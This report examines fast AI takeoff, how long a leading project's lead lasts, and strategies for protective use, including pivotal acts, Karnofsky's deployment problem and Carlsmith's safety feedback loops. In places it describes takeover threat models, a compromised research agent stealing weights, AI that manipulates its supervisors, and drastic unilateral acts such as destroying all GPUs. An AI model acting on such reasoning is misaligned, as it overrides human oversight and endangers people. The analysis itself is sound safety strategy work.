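# Using powerful AI to protect the world during a fast takeoff, and which projects could do it safely

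## What is a fast takeoff, and how long would a leading project have?

A fast takeoff is a rise in artificial intelligence (AI) capability so quick that years of progress at today's pace happen in months or less. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". That phrase now usually means a fast takeoff in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

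Writers disagree about how quickly a fast takeoff would happen. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes older definitions, by which the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant minutes, hours or days and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky meant weeks or less. Recent work mostly assumes a slower takeoff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes years of advances compressed into months or less. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

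Even the slower version would strain the people making decisions during it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century happening ten times as fast, while people still think, sleep and hold meetings at their normal speed. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

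In this report, a project is any organisation that builds frontier AI, whether a company, a government programme or an international body. Its main product is a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, and otherwise misaligned. Protective use means using highly capable AI mainly to lower the chance of catastrophe, including catastrophe caused by other AI. For example, a project might have its AI find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers exploit them.

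A project considering protective use must weigh action risk, the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the risk that others cause one while the project holds back. For example, keeping a new model switched off for three months of tests lowers a company's action risk, but it raises inaction risk if a careless rival is two months behind, because the rival will have an equally capable model a month before the tests end. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the project's lead, which is the time the next project needs to reach the same capability.

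### How AI research could feed on itself

Only a few thousand people work on frontier AI research today. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, OpenAI's computing power alone could supply the equivalent of 20 million more researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and a model uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. These AI researchers would then improve the software they run on.

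A simple model from the economics of innovation describes the loop. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much a fixed stock of chips can achieve with it, and let E stand for effective research labour. Then:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as projects can hire. After full automation E grows with A itself, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Writing E = kA, substituting, and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, with c = k^λ a constant:

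(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the "returns to research effort". If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. Progress continues at a constant rate if r equals 1 and fades if r is below 1.

The best available estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training roughly every 4.5 months. Full automation has not happened yet, but if it began at that pace, the first nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would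 then be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks.

These figures are less certain than their decimals suggest. The 90% credible intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in the first two the data are also consistent with progress that fades. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that twice as many researchers produce more than twice as much. Standard growth theory caps λ at 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still a fast takeoff by any of the recent definitions.

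### What could slow the loop down

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions. The model already includes the first, diminishing returns, as β, but the estimate may be too favourable. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the progress they credit to better ideas may have come from more chips. Other gaps in the data have the opposite effect, since most estimates leave out improvements made after an AI model's initial training.

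Shortages of compute or data could also slow a takeoff. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they must grow this way. Small experiments sometimes predict large results well, and better methods of extrapolation could make them more useful. The supply of internet text is on course to be too small after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research can also be checked this way, though most of biology cannot.

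Tasks that resist automation may matter more. If AI did nine-tenths of a sequence of research steps instantly and people did the last tenth at their usual speed, the whole sequence would go only ten times faster. Something like this has already happened in practice. *My picture of the present in AI*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, estimated that engineering work had sped up 1.6 times but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is one part of research labour and labour is one of several inputs. Economic modelling by Tom Davidson and others indicates that fast enough automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but there is little data on which tasks will resist automation.

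The last friction is that a frontier training run can take three months or more. On the 17-month path above, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, so by then each run would have to deliver several doublings, or most gains would have to come from changes that need no new run. Ord treats the time one trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, as the neglected variable in this debate. With a fixed generation time, progress can still outpace any exponential if each round brings a larger gain than the last. But it cannot shoot up towards infinity at a particular date, which the simple equation implies it would do when r is above 1.

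Physical experiments are slower still. Luuk simulated an ideal researcher who always chose the most promising hypothesis. The researcher needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery in a digital field, and 902 units in a physical field where each test took a hundred times as long. In a fast takeoff, progress on vaccines and factories could therefore be much slower than progress in software, which would limit what a project could do with its AI in the early months.

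### How far automation has gone

The companies' own figures show a steep rise in 2026. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents succeeded at its researchers' real tasks. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

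Outside measurement comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that a model completes with 50% success. Chan and colleagues note that the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Such tests can understate what a well-funded project gets from its models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. Cyberattacks and research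 take different skills, but tests of either can understate a model's ability when the budget is too small. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most each use at least $23,000 worth a day at list prices.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks inside the company, is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the feedback loop. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

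The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Self-ratings are unreliable, but if these are even partly right, most of the individual gain does not translate into faster progress, as the frictions would lead us to expect.

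Sceptics of a fast takeoff also have good evidence, most of it about judgement. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares popular forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted, and he says the gap is widening.

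Two tests of how well AI can speed up AI training code gave very different results. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (2026) reports that results on Anthropic's internal test rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. METR gave agents a harder version, in which volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. The best two of six models gained 1 and 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Those were mid-2026 models, and newer ones may do better. Still, an intelligence explosion would consist largely of this harder work, improving systems that experts have already improved.

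So the loop is running, but people are still part of it. In a RAND study, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Forecasts of when that will change differ by a year or more. One extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has AI close to fully automating research by the end of 2027. Chan and colleagues extend METR's trend and expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects several months long. Both methods assume that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to judgement, which the sceptics dispute.

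### How long a lead lasts

The time a leading project has is its gap over the follower, measured in months of progress at today's pace, divided by the follower's speed as a multiple of that pace. A six-month gap gives the leader six months if the follower moves at today's pace, but only about 18 days if the follower moves ten times faster.

| Gap, in progress at today's pace | Follower at today's pace | Follower twice as fast | Follower ten times as fast |
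|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6.5 weeks | 9 days |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 18 days |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 5 weeks |

Some current gaps in AI capabilities are about six months. Models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the AI research group Epoch AI. The gap between the top companies is harder to measure because each has stronger models in house than it sells.

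The table assumes a fixed gap, but the gap may grow during a takeoff. If the leader accelerates to ten times today's pace and the follower goes through the same stages six months later, the six months between them will come to contain five years of progress at today's pace. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that a modest lead could in this way become decisive, meaning large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. The 18-day figure applies when the follower has stayed close behind and both are moving fast. Whether the follower stays close depends largely on how much it can copy from the leader.

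The simplest way to copy a leading project is to steal its model's weights. A thief with enough chips to run them catches up at once, and in a takeoff also gains the leader's automated researchers. Automation creates new ways to do this. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who takes over one agent may not need a human accomplice. Distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, is slower and needs no break-in, but it recovers only part of the stronger model's ability. A leader can make distillation harder by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up the revenue and protection that a public release would have provided.

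A lead based on a better training method is easier to copy than one based on an enormous cluster of chips, because a single employee could take the method elsewhere. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in December 2026 that bear on which kind of lead the companies have. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a design from 2022, could perform 10^26 operations in about 100 days, and many companies and governments could assemble such a cluster.

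Kaplan's comparison of older models supports the same point. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Anthropic seems to think rivals could use its own methods just as easily. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details could show rivals how to go faster.

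Compute still matters a good deal. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and some methods bring large gains only at large scale, so a follower with little compute benefits less from a stolen idea than one with a lot. Even so, a project would be unwise to assume that its lead in a takeoff will be as long as its lead today.

A lead gives safety researchers more time only if the project slows its capability work and moves people, AI labour and compute to testing and alignment. If a project six months ahead keeps building at full speed, it stays ahead, but its safety researchers have no more time to study each new model than they would have had in a close race. When the project does slow down, the follower closes the gap, so each month of lead can be used only once.

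Current practice falls well short of that. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave 6% of its research compute to safety in one week of July 2026, although the company notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models. At that share, a six-month lead gives safety work the equivalent of 11 days on the whole research cluster, and an 18-day lead about one day. A project that devoted all its research compute to safety would have the full 18 days. If it then found a serious flaw in its model, it could perhaps patch it, but with three-month training runs it could not retrain the model from scratch before the follower caught up.

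## Could one project end the danger with a single decisive act?

A pivotal act is a single action, usually one that relies on AI, that drastically raises the chance that humanity survives advanced AI. The usual example is a project using its AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The proposal appeals to people who expect a fast takeoff because a project's lead may last only weeks or months, and after a pivotal act the project would no longer need to stay ahead.

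Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term, and the idea developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit he co-founded in 2000. MIRI writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### What counts as a pivotal act

*Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" once covered disasters too, which left researchers with no word for the actions that would win. By late 2021 they used it only for good events that settle the outcome or drastically improve the odds, as opposed to existential catastrophes, the bad counterparts.

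The definition is deliberately narrow because people who learn that their work matters less than they had hoped are tempted to argue that it is still relevant through a long chain of effects. Arbital gives the example of a researcher with an AI safety grant who writes about robotic cars and unemployed truck drivers because that paper is easier to finish. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile and so more likely to start an AI arms race. All of that may be true, but truck drivers' jobs are one of many influences on growth, so the effect on humanity's survival would be tiny.

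Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that holds a few aces. Each ace represents a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A black ace is one that ruins the future, and a red ace is one that goes well. Changing the aces left in the deck from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, nor would dealing the cards 1% more slowly be pivotal.

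An AI could be locked up so tightly that it can only prove theorems that people chose in advance. A computer checks each proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Such a system might be very safe, but nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world if we learned it was provable. Arbital also lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, among events that are not pivotal, because it would not help solve the alignment problem.

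Using an AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed would count as a decisive act. Each copy would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing everyone else. Arbital treats a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as a borderline case.

### The argument for a limited AI

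In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good future, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before. A good future depends on careful decisions about what it should be, and MIRI expects anyone who rushes them to get them badly wrong. So humanity needs a stable period in which to make those decisions and finish aligning fully autonomous AI. That period cannot begin while someone might at any moment build an AI that kills everyone, so somebody has to end this danger first. MIRI thinks this will take a new technology, and that AGI will arrive before any other that could do it. Whoever ends the danger will therefore probably use AGI, on a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.

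MIRI calls the system that would do this a "minimal aligned AGI". It is an aligned AI with only the abilities the job requires, because every further ability is one more thing to align. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains that a project should limit its system in addition to doing the strongest safety work it can, and that the design should still fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than intended. He was correcting readers who took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as if a project could do less safety work by keeping its system weak.

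The project also needs a detailed understanding of how its AI solves problems, a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, and an organisation people can trust with the attempt. MIRI believed in 2017 that no existing project met all of its conditions.

Yudkowsky put a time limit on the plan in a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In the best case, according to Ngo and Yudkowsky, very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that too many would have it, and one of them would turn it up to a level that destroyed the world. The first few would have to use their AGI to prevent this, and they should choose the least dangerous act that would work. *Practically A Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, retells this as a dilemma for careful people who get AGI first. They risk causing the catastrophe themselves if they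 act (action risk) and wasting their advantage until someone careless catches up if they don't (inaction risk).

Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which companies train and run AI. He uses it to show roughly how powerful an act would have to be and how far outside acceptable politics it would fall, not as a proposal. He thinks an AI would be easier to align for some other act, since an AI that destroyed chips would have to deal with the whole complicated outside world, but he did not name that act in the conversation.

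A fast takeoff could leave a project with less than three months, and physical work would not speed up as much as software research. The project could have an AI able to design the necessary technology but not enough time to build it.

### Could such an AI be limited enough to be safe?

The ideal AI would be strong enough to perform a pivotal act but too weak to do much damage if its developers had aligned it badly. Google Maps is perfectly safe but, as Arbital notes, cannot perform such an act. Yudkowsky thinks that no AI can meet both conditions. His argument, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is that the act has to overcome other projects that do not want to stop and are about as capable as the one trying to stop them. If a weak AI could do that, people could probably do it now without AI. So the AI must be able to find plans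 that its developers could not, and an AI with that ability is dangerous unless it is aligned.

A project might instead limit what its AI thinks about. Ngo suggested that developers could build systems that understand the world far better than people do but are less inclined to pursue goals in it, for instance by training them mainly on mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the two problems have so much in common, and that the most a developer can hope for is a system that refuses to drive blue cars. He expected the first workable solution to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics that it did not need. The rest would be letting it think about one dangerous topic without producing a plan that killed everyone.

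Ngo was somewhat encouraged by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky conceded that a system with many shallow patterns might prove one hard theorem safely, but he did not think this would carry over to alignment work. Today's leading models are general systems, not specialised theorem provers, which fits the comparison with cars. If general models remain the cheapest way to get strong abilities in any one field, a project that wants a minimal AGI will have to remove or block abilities that its model already has.

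Blocking an AI's abilities is weaker protection than never creating them. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, a reader asked whether a project could leave a known flaw unsolved and run its AI only at a scale where the flaw did not show. The reply was that a project that had to rely heavily on this would be in a really bad state. A better-designed AI would never search for solutions to problems its developers did not want solved. Developers have not shown that today's general models work this way.

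It would also be hard to check the AI's plan before using it. A computer can check a proof that no person could have found, so a mathematician need not trust the system that wrote it, but there is no such check for a plan to change the world. If the plan relies on facts about engineering or human behaviour that people do not know, they cannot work out all of its consequences in advance. Limits on the AI could make a pivotal act less dangerous, but they could not replace good evidence that the AI is aligned.

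Ngo raised another candidate for the act, having AI solve the alignment problem faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than engineering work because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He argued that a project able to do that safely should have performed an easier pivotal act first.

### What the plan does to a project and its rivals

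Critch thinks that planning a decisive act would cause harm years before anyone carried it out. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the first of Critch's two essays on the subject, describes what would happen to an organisation that planned to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example through sabotage or threats. It would have to hire people who accepted a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would notice and stop cooperating. As the team grew, its members would start to suspect newcomers who doubted the plan. Once the project had a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

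Rivals would also learn of the plan, if only because staff change jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. A project meant to reduce inaction risk could therefore increase it. The second essay adds that chief executives would have to wonder whether employees willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day turn the AI on their own company. These are predictions about human behaviour, and Critch does not offer a real project as evidence. According to Critch, the leading AI companies of 2022 did not hold the philosophy.

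Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every other project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system, but disagrees about who should stop them. Critch argues that a company will develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. They can then help to regulate AI, so the company need not do everything itself at the last minute. Critch even supports developing ways to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies are not the ones planning to do it.

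Readers of the essay replied that most people who favour pivotal acts do so because they expect nobody else to act. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, concedes that even if people agreed about the risk, there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. Another reader wrote that a plan with more political support needs less powerful technology. This seems right, and since a weaker AI is easier to align, political work has value even for a project that expects to act alone in the end.

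Critch's second essay proposes a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of the necessary change. Critch's example is an "immune system" for AI, in which the internet would be far more secure and a network of devices could shut down hardware that seemed to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act for one institution to impose this system on the world, but Critch argues that if many built it piece by piece, the world would change gradually and nobody would have reason to fear a sudden takeover.

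Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer and deal with countries that refused to take part. Other readers pointed to the difficulty of detecting rogue AI at all:

- A detector that reacts too readily would shut down ordinary computers everywhere.
- A detector that reacts too reluctantly would miss some rogue systems.
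- A detector that never changes would fall behind new kinds of AI.
- A detector that receives constant updates would give attackers a way in through the updates.

But a single company that tried to police the world's computers would face all of these problems too, and it would have far less legitimacy than a group of states.

A longer reply to the second essay separates two meanings of "safer". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked some tests for the virus. This limited the harm from bad tests, but the shortage of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a shared process makes a careful project less likely to cause a catastrophe, but if the extra steps delay that project, a careless one becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe. How much this matters depends on whether the process slows every project or only the careful ones.

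### Whether the act is necessary and how long it would last

Some critics think the concept is misleading because it encourages people to look for heroic interventions. Complex systems mostly become safe through many modest measures. A nuclear power plant, for example, has layers of protection that keep one failure from spreading. Firefighters may save the plant in an emergency, but no engineer would rely mainly on them. One reader of Critch's second essay complained that the definition excludes a process with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. Such a process might well do more good than anything on Arbital's list.

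Defenders of a single decisive act answer that many helpful measures may still leave the danger in place, and that anyone with a serious plan must explain how it would end the danger. That demand is fair, but a plan made up of many measures could also meet it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether gradual improvements can make the world safe before someone builds a disastrous system, which depends on how much damage a single careless project could do.

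*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that the case for striking first with weapons holds only if attack is easier than defence. If defence is at least as easy, a project has just as much reason to build defences. Pessimists believe that no lawful defence would hold against a misaligned AGI, even with help from an equally capable aligned AGI. They imagine a careful company spending its one-year lead on cancer research while a careless one builds the system that kills everyone. Optimists expect a year to be enough for an aligned AI to help secure software and prepare for engineered diseases, so that the misaligned system would start from a weak position.

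The number of projects also matters. A leading project could give its rivals a safe design, but in the pessimists' scenario one refusal could be enough to cause disaster. If each of 12 rivals independently has a 95% chance of accepting the design, the chance that all accept is 0.95^12, or 54%. With 50 rivals, it falls to 8%. The number of rivals could also grow quickly, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

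Even a successful act might gain less time than its supporters expect. Shutting down every rival would remove the pressure of competition, but the project's leaders might still disagree about what to do next, or fear losing control of the AI they already have. They could then rush to choose the goals of a much more powerful system, which is the mistake that MIRI's stable period is supposed to prevent. Delay is valuable only if someone has a plan for using it. If an act would gain six years, the project would have to judge before acting whether researchers could solve alignment in that time.

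### Why MIRI turned to an international halt

By December 2020 MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed. They spent the next two years looking for other plans, and in 2023 they made policy and public communication their priorities. MIRI (2024) describes the new aim as an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of dangerous hands. Until shortly before then, MIRI had put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI.

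It became less hopeful about a technical solution, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, but more hopeful about a political one because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. These reactions are close to Critch's 2022 prediction that visible capabilities would persuade outsiders to help.

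MIRI described its policy efforts as very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a footnote that research was the institute's real strength, and that technical work on safety standards would influence governments and companies more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

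A halt is meant to achieve much of what the pivotal act was for by stopping others from building dangerous AI. It does not require anyone to build and align an AGI first, the step MIRI by then had least confidence in. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of its leaders, had come to believe that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting alignment. But a halt needs the consent or compliance of every country that could build AGI, and governments might not secure that before a fast takeoff began.

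In that case, whoever had the strongest AI would make the decision. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before fully self-improving systems spread, even if the attempt is risky. They might choose differently if they had a less drastic way to use their lead, such as spreading the work of protection over many smaller uses of AI, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes.

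## Could many smaller protective uses do the job instead?

A project could also use its AI for many smaller tasks, such as repairing software, testing other AI systems and checking whether rivals keep their agreements. None of these would have to save the world alone. Carlsmith calls the combined effect a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". This approach requires less of the AI than a pivotal act does, because no single system needs the power to overcome every rival, and other institutions can take part openly. But small uses take time to have a large combined effect, and in a fast takeoff a project may have only weeks.

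### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest early account in 2022. His "deployment problem" is the question of when a project should build and use powerful AI if it does not know how safe the AI is or how close its rivals are. He compared it to a race through a minefield in which one mine could kill all the racers. He also introduced the terms "action risk" and "inaction risk".

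The account follows two fictional organisations. Magma is a leading company that expects to build transformative AI (AI that could enormously speed up science and technology) within a year. It has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to use a comparable system. IAIA, an International AI Agency, tracks AI projects and censures or shuts down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty body. Karnofsky mostly imagines that its power is informal and governments follow its advice because it employs respected experts.

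| Phase | Magma | IAIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI is both powerful and reliably aligned | Works on alignment, guards its weights, makes deals with rivals, publishes evidence about the risks | Monitors projects, presses them to test and secure their systems, passes on safety research |
| 2. Magma has such an AI, but careless rivals remain | Uses it to improve alignment methods, repair software and look for rogue AI, while keeping its lead | Urges or requires others to match the best safety methods, and uses AI to enforce agreements |
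| 3. Misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere | Helps well-intentioned governments and groups to benefit from AI | Brokers agreements between powers that might otherwise try to dominate |

In the first phase, Magma's security has to keep out thieves and contain its own unproven AI. Magma might merge with a rival or let rivals own shares in it, so that they profit from its success and have less reason to race. IAIA can reward careful companies with an endorsement that helps them hire staff or obtain chips.

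The second phase begins when Magma is confident that one of its systems is powerful and aligned. Karnofsky doesn't call alignment "solved" at this point, because each more capable system will need new work. Magma has to keep making its AI more capable, since it cannot help contain careless projects once they have overtaken it. Safe AI that already does paid work throughout the economy would make it harder for a rogue system to earn money or find allies. Magma and IAIA might offer the most useful products only to countries that accept inspections.

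Throughout, Magma shares widely what makes AI safer and keeps secret what makes it more capable. It might publish a method for finding security flaws but would never publish its weights. Much information falls in between. If Magma demonstrates that a new model can manipulate its supervisors, other companies learn about a danger, but they also learn how capable the model is. Karnofsky would have Magma share such findings case by case, and only with cautious projects. He leaves open who decides which projects are cautious, and a company could easily conclude that its partners are careful and its competitors reckless.

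These measures could fail if alignment methods stop working on more capable systems, careless developers outspend careful ones, or a small amount of dangerous AI does catastrophic damage despite a much larger amount of safe AI. In that case IAIA would urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. Karnofsky thinks the people who make this request should already have good relationships with the governments concerned, because officials might otherwise decide to deploy the most advanced AI before their rivals do. He also considers whether Magma should, as a last resort, gamble on an AI that might be misaligned.

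Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are both good actors and see each other that way. He knows this is rosy, but it lets him ask which strategies would be available at all. If the two distrusted each other, Magma would rely more on steps it could take alone, and IAIA might treat it as an opponent. The assumption also limits what outsiders can learn from his account about a real company, because a company that wanted to dominate the world would also guard its weights, extend its lead and offer its AI to governments.

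Success was far from certain, even with good actors. Two researchers who extended the scenario soon afterwards estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe, one at 25% and the other at 56%. They thought a few months of full-time study could move the first estimate to anywhere from 10% to 50% and the second to anywhere from 42% to 78%. The more pessimistic researcher doubted that Magma could keep the danger from other projects low for more than a few years. The other gave a 10% to 60% chance that AI would follow its developers' intentions without months of special work. Both forecasts were made when AI did very little research, so they are poor guides to the odds in late 2026.

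The same researchers proposed that companies agree to deploy whichever AI turns out to be most aligned, no matter who built it. In their toy model, one company puts a third more resources into alignment than its rival, but luck also affects the result. After testing its own system, the more careful company has about a 30% chance of concluding that the world would be better off deploying the rival's, and few companies would find it easy to act on that conclusion.

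The name Magma has outlived the original scenario. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later plan, uses it for its own responsible developer.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith starts from a simple model. A project's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The project avoids disaster as long as the frontier stays within the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that make this more likely:

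- Safety progress extends the range.
- Risk evaluation tells the project how close it is to the limit.
- Capability restraint is the ability to stop before the limit.

He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the path is clear.

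In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), Carlsmith argues that projects should use AI to strengthen all three security factors. AI could run alignment experiments, forecast the dangers of a new model or help states design limits they can enforce. He describes two feedback loops. The capability loop drives an intelligence explosion. In the safety loop, people use AI that is safe enough to strengthen the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable AI to strengthen those factors further. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or slow it down.

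According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, one of these companies.

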